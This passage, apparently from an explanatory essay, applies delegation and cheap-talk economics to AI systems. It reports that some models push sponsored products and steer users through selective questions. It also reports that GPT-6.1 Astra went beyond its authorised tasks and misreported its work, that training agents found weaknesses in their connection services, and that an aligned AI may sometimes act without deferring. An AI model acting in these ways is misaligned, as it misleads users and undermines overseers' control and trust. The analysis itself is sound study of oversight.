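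The researchers nearly missed this result because their original program took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line from these numbers to the states. This worked when the messages were plain figures. With the hint, however, some messages read "Interval 7" and others "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", and the program treated 7 and 0.51 as values on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 used the exact seven-interval partition in 80 percent of its messages, but the program gave it an information score of 0.170 and counted two intervals.

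They corrected the program to handle each format separately, which raised the score to 0.540, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529. They also searched the messages directly for correct intervals, which needs no fitted line. The percentages above come from that search. The mistake affected the scores for prompts with a hint, but not the scores of 0.82 to 0.96 for ordinary prompts.

A model that names the right intervals may be relying on a memorized formula rather than working them out, because the formula for the boundaries is standard and was very likely in the training data. To test this, the researchers gave the models a number of intervals two higher than the true one, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true partition in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, and no other model did so in more than 2 percent. GPT-5.5 often replied with labels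 such as "Interval 9", so it may produce intervals for whatever number it receives.

### Honesty, strategy or neither

We can't conclude from these results that language models are honest advisors, because most of the ordinary messages were bare numbers, and we can't tell whether the model meant them as reports of the state or as the budget it wanted. For example, when the state is 0.40 and the bias 0.12, "0.52" is a false report of the state but a truthful statement of the budget the advisor wants.

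The models also had no reason to be vague, because the principal in this experiment was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages paired with the true states. If a model always adds 0.12, the program subtracts it, so the exaggeration gains the model nothing. With such a principal, the advisor's loss is 0.0144 if it reveals the state and 0.0496 if it uses the equilibrium partition. The advisor is in the same position as one that has committed to a reporting rule, and the first section showed that such an advisor would choose complete honesty. The hint accordingly raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 comparisons.

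The prompt told the models none of this. It said only that a receiver would read the message and choose an action. A model that assumed a trusting receiver would serve its own interests best by adding its bias, while one that assumed a sceptical receiver would expect her to correct for it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness is to their advantage, and propose testing that next.

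The models may not have been pursuing the payoff at all. In Cai and Wang's laboratory, an advisor who misled the principal earned more points. A language model gets nothing for a high payoff, and writing "your payoff is" into a prompt doesn't give it a desire for one. The bias did affect the messages, since the models added almost exactly the right amount, but they may have treated the prompt as an instruction to state the advisor's preferred action. The similar results for the payoff and honesty prompts fit that explanation at least as well as strategic exaggeration.

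Misunderstanding seems less important, at least for the reasoning models. When they were asked outside the game what each side would want in a given state, they were right about both sides in 41 of 45 cases, compared with 39 of 60 for the other models.

The study is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and each model played without feedback or practice. The researchers have published all the messages and their code, so others can check the analysis. Within this design, the models clearly reveal more than equilibrium allows. Applying this finding to a sales assistant that writes whole paragraphs, or to a model trained to increase sales, is much more speculative.

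### When a sponsor is paying

Tests with sponsored products come closer to a commercial adviser's conflict of interest. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), ten openly available models recommended a sponsored option in 47 percent of trials on average. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so in 53 percent. When the user added a short request for a comparison, the rate fell to 1 percent for the openly available models and to zero for the OpenAI models.

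This request from the user cut GPT-4o's rate to zero, while the most effective rewrite of the operator's instructions cut it from 45 to 26 percent.

The sponsor gains as much from a sale whether or not the user asks for a comparison, so a strategic advisor who cared about that gain would look for another way to steer her. The models may instead have been following whichever instruction seemed most relevant, without continuing to pursue the sponsor's goal. But a comparison may also give the user facts that make a biased recommendation hard to defend, in which case the situation is no longer pure cheap talk.

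An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks. Suppose a sponsored laptop has the best battery but a poor screen. The assistant asks how much battery life matters, the user answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the laptop that fits her answer. It hasn't lied, but it never asked about the screen, which she cares about more. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. An explicit instruction to steer through questions affected the outcome, but a mild commercial instruction did not.

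The advice game doesn't allow for this kind of influence, because its advisor already knows the state. In the shopping case, the best choice depends partly on information the user has, and a biased assistant can avoid learning it. Asking the assistant to be honest about what it knows would therefore not solve the problem.

### Models that receive advice

An AI system can also be the principal, as when a purchasing agent reads sellers' claims, but the evidence on this case is more limited. *Information Bargaining* (2025) used language models to study how a receiver responds to an informed sender. It studied Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits to a reporting rule in advance, rather than cheap talk. The researchers first compared five models with published theory in 62 settings and kept only the two whose answers matched it closely enough, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Those two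 then behaved as the researchers had predicted. Because the other three models were excluded, the study is better evidence that some models can reason through such games than that AI principals generally will.

Messages can also change how a model acts even when they carry no private information. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had small models play repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players know all the payoffs. The models changed their action from one round to the next 64 percent of the time without messages, and 19 percent of the time when they could exchange a non-binding sentence before each round.

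A good way to test an AI principal would be to give it an advisor with a known bias and measure how much it discounts the advice. The principals in Cai and Wang's experiment discounted advice too little. An AI purchasing agent that did the same with sellers' claims would repeat the mistake in every transaction, and sellers could learn exactly how much to exaggerate.

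## How could an AI system's autonomy depend on its alignment?

Suppose the manager is deciding whether to let an AI system set her budgets. The system estimates what the projects merit and then adds its bias, b. If its errors cancel out on average, her expected loss from delegating is b² plus the average squared error of its estimates. If she decides alone, she loses the average squared error of her own estimates. She should therefore delegate when

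b² + the system's squared error < her own squared error.

A manager who knows only that the state lies between 0 and 1 has an average squared error of 0.083. If the system's average squared error is 0.01, a typical miss of 0.1 (1 million dollars), she should delegate as long as its bias b is below √(0.083 − 0.01), or about 0.27.

| Manager's squared error | System's squared error | Largest tolerable bias |
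|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.083 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 0.083 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.083 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

This rule is only an illustration, because it compares full delegation with deciding alone, leaving out advice and caps, and treats the bias as known. If the manager is unsure of the bias, she should replace b² with its average over the values she thinks possible. Large biases then matter even when unlikely. A 1 percent chance of a bias of 3 (30 million dollars) adds 0.09 to her expected loss, which is enough to rule out full delegation to an otherwise unbiased system.

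### Accuracy, values and reach

Herrmann and colleagues develop this kind of comparison into a general framework for delegating to AI. They object that classic models such as Dessein's assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. Their principal is uncertain how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to hers, and which decisions and options it has access to (its *reach*).

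One of their examples involves a trade-off between accuracy and values. Alice has a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She can open it and receive that amount, or leave it closed and receive nothing. On her own, she always opens it and receives 2 on average. Bob is better informed because he first learns one of the two amounts that the box doesn't contain.

If Bob shared Alice's aims, he would leave the box closed when the remaining possibilities were −5 and 3, and open it otherwise. She would then get 2.33 on average. In the example, however, opening the box either adds 4 to Bob's payoff or subtracts 3 from it, with equal probability. When it adds 4, he always opens the box, so Alice gets 2 on average, the same as without him. When it subtracts 3, he opens the box only if he has ruled out −5, and she gets 1.83 on average. Her overall average is 1.92, which is less than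 she would get without him, so she should keep the decision.

Smaller differences in values would do no harm here. As long as Bob gains less than 1 extra from opening the box, or loses less than 1.5, he makes the same choices Alice would make with his information. The budget example has no such margin, because the head can adjust a budget by any amount, so any bias changes his choice. How much misalignment a principal can tolerate therefore depends on the decision as well as on the agent.

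In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims and differ only in reach. Alice faces one of three boxes at random, and Bob faces one of five, which are Alice's three and two better ones.

| Box | Possible contents | Average | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob |
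| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob |

Both would leave the third box closed. Alice therefore gets 0.67 on average by herself and 1.90 if she delegates, even though Bob is no wiser than she is. She would still gain if she paid him anything less than 1.23 per decision, so delegating can be worthwhile even if the agent wants some of her money. An agent's reach can also hurt her, since it may include options that are much worse for her than any of her own.

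### Why delegating everything is different

Herrmann and colleagues distinguish between delegating a particular kind of decision and being willing to delegate any decision at all. Even if the agent has the same values as the principal, the second requires *total trust*. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, she must expect it to be at least t as well:

E[X | the agent's expectation of X is at least t] ≥ t, for every X and every t.

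Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that a principal prefers delegating in every decision problem exactly when this condition holds. Overconfidence is enough to violate it. Suppose the projects that the head expects to earn at least 8 million dollars earn only 7 million on average. If he can buy projects for 8 million each, he will buy exactly those, and the manager will lose an average of 1 million per project. He may still be far better than she is at most other decisions.

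When the principal and agent can differ in values as well as beliefs, Herrmann and colleagues prove that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment. Whenever the principal would strictly prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the principal might face a rich enough range of choices.

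The budget example shows why even a small bias fails this test. Suppose the only choice is between two automatic rules, one that spends exactly what the projects merit and one that spends 1 million more. The manager needs no information to choose the first. A head with a bias of 0.1, or any bias above 0.05, would choose the second. For a smaller bias, the manager could construct a similar choice by making the second rule less generous.

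Few principals face every possible decision, so the theorem is mainly an argument against unlimited authority. Delegating a narrower range of decisions can work even when the principal and the agent would disagree. Herrmann and colleagues describe a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The principal thinks the probability of rain is 0.5. The agent's forecast will be either 0.6 or 0.4, but the principal believes these forecasts are far too cautious, because rain is certain when the forecast is 0.6 and impossible when it is 0.4.

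She should let the agent decide at any price, because delegating never leaves her worse off than deciding alone. At a price of 0.55 she would refuse the bet herself, while the agent accepts it exactly when it will rain, for an average gain of 0.225. At 0.9 the agent always refuses, and so would she. They do disagree, since she would accept at 0.9 if she knew that the agent had said 0.6.

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes a way to grant an AI agent authority by type of decision. Each of the agent's skills has one of four trust levels: the agent may only draft actions, act once a person approves, act while a person checks a sample, or act freely subject to a later audit. In a single call, a sales agent might assess potential customers at the highest level and negotiate contracts at the lowest. A program can lower a skill's level after a serious setback, but only a person can raise it.

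### Adjusting authority as evidence accumulates

The principal's best choice can change as the system, or her own information, improves or deteriorates. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that authority should therefore be reversible. An AI agent's authority can become inappropriate after an update to its model or tools, or even when the agent hasn't changed. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a policy that moves a running agent between levels of authority. The policy's thresholds are asymmetric, so the level can depend on the agent's history as well as on current conditions.

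Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats authority as a weight instead of a set of levels. At each step, an organisation has a recommendation from the AI and another from an established process that it has checked independently. It carries out

α × the AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × the established recommendation,

where α is between 0 and 1. The organisation chooses α by planning ahead under uncertainty about hidden conditions, such as the state of a market. A risk measure penalises high values of α. It multiplies how uncertain the organisation's beliefs are, how sharply they have just shifted, and how costly the conditions it considers likely would be. The AI's own stated confidence has no direct effect on the weight.

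Dixon tested the policy on simulated investment portfolios. The table shows average annual growth over 500 runs for each kind of AI.

| Quality of the AI | Established process alone | AI alone | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

When the fragile AI failed, the largest fall in the portfolio's value averaged 12.5 percent with the adaptive weight, compared with 34.8 percent for the AI alone. But the adaptive weight lowered the growth rate by 2.8 points when the AI was perfect, and when the AI was bad, the policy did worse than ignoring it.

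Dixon also compared the adaptive policy with five simpler rules. It scored best in three of four settings. In the fourth, where the AI was persistently poor, it lost to a rule that shrinks quickly towards the established process. But the score was a governance objective that penalises risky delegation, and the adaptive policy was designed to optimise that objective. On risk-adjusted return alone, the policy only tied with a rule based on the AI's stated confidence. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its results bear more on changes in the quality of evidence than on differences in values.

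Putting a weight on an agent's recommendation is less reliable if the agent responds to the weight. Suppose the manager would choose 0.5 on her own, and the head, whose bias is 0.1, recommends exactly what he wants. Her best weight on his figure is 0.89, which lowers her loss from 0.0100 under full delegation to 0.0089. But if he knows the weight, he can undo it by exaggerating, just as he undid the formula that subtracted 0.1 from his reports.

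An agent can also earn a high weight by behaving well while the stakes are low, as the enemy does in Sobel's model. Even with an honest agent, the principal must choose carefully which record to use. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends basing the agent's authority on how often its work is right before anyone corrects it. Suppose an AI gets 80 percent of cases right and reviewers fix three quarters of its mistakes. The finished work is right 95 percent of the time, but if a manager removes the reviewers because of that figure, accuracy will fall to 80 percent.

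### Small errors in the goal

In the running example, a small bias causes a small loss because the agent wants to stop close to what the principal wants. An AI system that pursues an incomplete goal may not stop there. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a system whose objective leaves out some things a person cares about. They gave conditions under which pursuing it indefinitely makes her worse off without limit. The main conditions are that everything she values competes for the same resources, and that the less she has of something, the more each unit of it matters.

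Suppose the manager has $10 million to spend, and values spending E million on equipment and M million on maintenance at ln E + ln M. The AI's objective includes only equipment.

| Equipment | Maintenance | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5 | 2.53 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.93 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the AI spends money that nobody was using, and the manager benefits. Once the budget runs out, it can buy more equipment only by cutting maintenance, and her losses grow as it gets better at finding things to cut. A test that covers only the first two rows would make the AI look well aligned. Giving such a system more options increases the harm from its misalignment, whereas the head's bias of 0.1 would still cause a loss of 0.01 if he had more options.

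Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either preventing the system from changing anything its objective doesn't mention or letting the person keep revising the objective while the system works. The first remedy is a form of limited delegation. In the example, a rule that maintenance must stay at 5 million would stop the AI at the second row. But this remedy requires someone to know which things the objective leaves out, or to be able to hold constant everything it doesn't mention.

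How useful b is as a summary of an AI's alignment therefore depends on the kind of error the AI makes. A system that consistently recommends slightly too much fits the delegation models well. If a system's goals leave something out, the principal also needs to know how strongly it will pursue those goals and what it can affect.

### Changing the agent's preferences

Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom* that economists normally take the agent's goals as given and look for incentives that make him act in the principal's interest. AI developers also try to choose the agent's goals. The difference is one of degree, since parents and managers try to instil goals too, and developers have to work within the limits of their software.

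When training works, it can reduce the manager's loss more than a limit on discretion does. Under full delegation, cutting the bias from 0.10 to 0.09 reduces her loss by 0.0019, while the best cap for a bias of 0.1 reduces it by only 0.0013. But training also changes what she can learn from her tests. If a developer trains the system until the 36 tests described earlier no longer show a clear excess in its budgets, a bias of almost 1 million dollars could easily remain.

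Korinek and Balwit describe three points where training can go wrong. People may fail to work out what they want, they may fail to convey it to the system, or the system may fail to translate the goal into the right actions. The standard delegation model leaves out the first two, because it assumes that the principal knows her payoff exactly and that the agent's differs from it in a known way.

They also ask whose goals should count. In one example, a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and keeps it unchanged after learning that it increases political polarisation. The system does what its operator wants, so its bias relative to him may be zero, but it harms other people. The rule at the start of this section would leave such harm out of both sides unless the manager herself cared about it.

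### When the person knows more about the goal

In delegation theory, the agent has the private information. With AI, the person often knows something the agent doesn't, which is what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models an AI system that aims to serve a person but is unsure what she prefers. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide whether it may go ahead.

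Suppose the action is worth 1 to her with probability p and costs her 1 otherwise, and only she knows which. If p is 0.6, the AI expects 0.2 from acting and nothing from switching itself off. If it waits and she always decides correctly, it expects 0.6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, it expects p − ε. When p is above one half, waiting is therefore better than acting exactly when

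ε < 1 − p.

The AI should defer as long as the person is wrong less often than it would be by going ahead. At p = 0.99, she has to be right more than 99 percent of the time. An AI that is confident about her wishes therefore has little reason to wait, even when its confidence is misplaced and waiting would help her most. This version of the game also assumes that the person considers each case. If she approves everything, as users of coding tools nearly do, waiting has the same result as acting.

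The person's power to stop the AI resembles the veto in Dessein's model, where the head distorted his proposals to get them past the manager. In the basic off-switch game, the AI has no reason to distort its proposals, because it shares the person's aims and she knows everything relevant.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber and colleagues changed the second assumption by giving both sides private information. They found that an AI may still do best to act without letting a person intervene, even if that person is perfectly rational and shares its aims. For example, suppose an AI assistant wants to make a change to an office's computers. Only the assistant knows whether the change is type A or B, and only the user knows whether the week will be quiet or busy. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the change's value to both the assistant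 and the user.

| | Quiet week | Busy week |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | −1 | 3 |
| Type B | 3 | −5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user doesn't know whether a change is type A or type B. She approves changes in quiet weeks, when they are worth 1 on average, and refuses them in busy weeks, when they are worth -1 on average. The average payoff is 0.5. If the assistant instead makes type A changes without asking and waits only with type B, she can infer that any change it waits on is type B, and she approves those only in quiet weeks. The average payoff rises to 1.25, although she would have stopped half of the type A changes if she had known their type.

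If the assistant could tell her the type, it could always wait and they would get 1.5. But Garber and colleagues found that limited communication, though it never lowers the expected payoff, can make an AI defer less in the best joint plan. A developer who wants a system to stay easy to stop may therefore have to accept somewhat worse results, even if the system is perfectly aligned.

### Limits that may not hold

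The theory assumes that an agent with a cap of 9 million dollars never spends more. AI systems can breach their limits, so a principal needs to know how often a limit will hold. Suppose the manager sets the best cap, but with some probability it fails and the system spends its preferred amount. At b = 0.4, her loss is 0.0747 if the cap holds, 0.1600 if it fails and 0.0833 if she decides alone. She should delegate only if the cap fails less than about 10 percent of the time. At b = 0.3, she can tolerate a failure rate of up to about 81 percent. Limits need to be most reliable for the agents whose preferences are furthest from the principal's, and those agents also have the most to gain from breaking their limits.

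The limits on what an agent may do are often unclear from the start. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn 100,000 dollars into 1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, when it must ask the user, and whether it may pass work on to other agents. Kolt also doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for such problems among people, will work on agents that make hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed and scale.

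In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model tended in internal tests to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Inaccurate disclosure makes overstepping more serious, because a principal who can't trust an agent's account of its work will find it harder to notice a breach.

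GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at finishing tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Korinek and Balwit argue more generally that an agent needs freedom of action to be useful, and that the same freedom makes misalignment harmful.

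OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions better results on professional work but no tests of whether the model stays within scope, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much that problem has shrunk.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had also tightened the limits on models in training. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had first kept a few restricted connections for tasks such as logging. When it set AI agents to look for weaknesses, they found some in almost every service that provided these connections. OpenAI then resumed training its most advanced models with no internet access. A principal who can't enforce a precise limit may do better with a cruder one that is easier to enforce, even if it rules out some useful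 actions.

### What developers measure instead of bias

Some developers say that autonomy should grow with trust. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, but it sets no numerical threshold. OpenAI linked its ban on internet access during training to the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and intends to keep the ban until it considers its safeguards adequate. The ban therefore depends on the strength of the safeguards as well as the model's own preferences.

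Users also extend autonomy on their own. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reported that experienced users of Claude Code let it work without individual approvals more often than new users did, but interrupted it more often too. This suggests that they had moved from checking each step to watching for problems, though it doesn't show whether their trust was justified.

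The tests behind these decisions mostly count failures, and none of the examples here estimates b. OpenAI checked whether GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within its authorisation and reported its work accurately. Anthropic's published figures for Claude Code's automatic mode give the share of dangerous commands that its classifier blocked, so they measure a safeguard around the model. *Minimal Oversight* proposes that organisations track how often an agent's uncorrected work is right.

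A biased system can have a low failure rate, and an unbiased one can have a higher rate. A budgeting system that always spends 1 million dollars too much but never exceeds its cap would pass every test of staying within scope. Another system might want exactly the right budgets but sometimes exceed its cap because a division really needs more. It would fail some of those tests even though its bias is zero. The first system is the familiar agent of delegation theory, and the manager can work out how much discretion to give it. The second sometimes exceeds the cap she sets, so she can't tell from the cap what it will do.

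The manager could estimate b directly by comparing the system's budgets with her own estimates over many decisions. This is practical for routine budgets but much harder for long projects, where wider autonomy would save her the most work.
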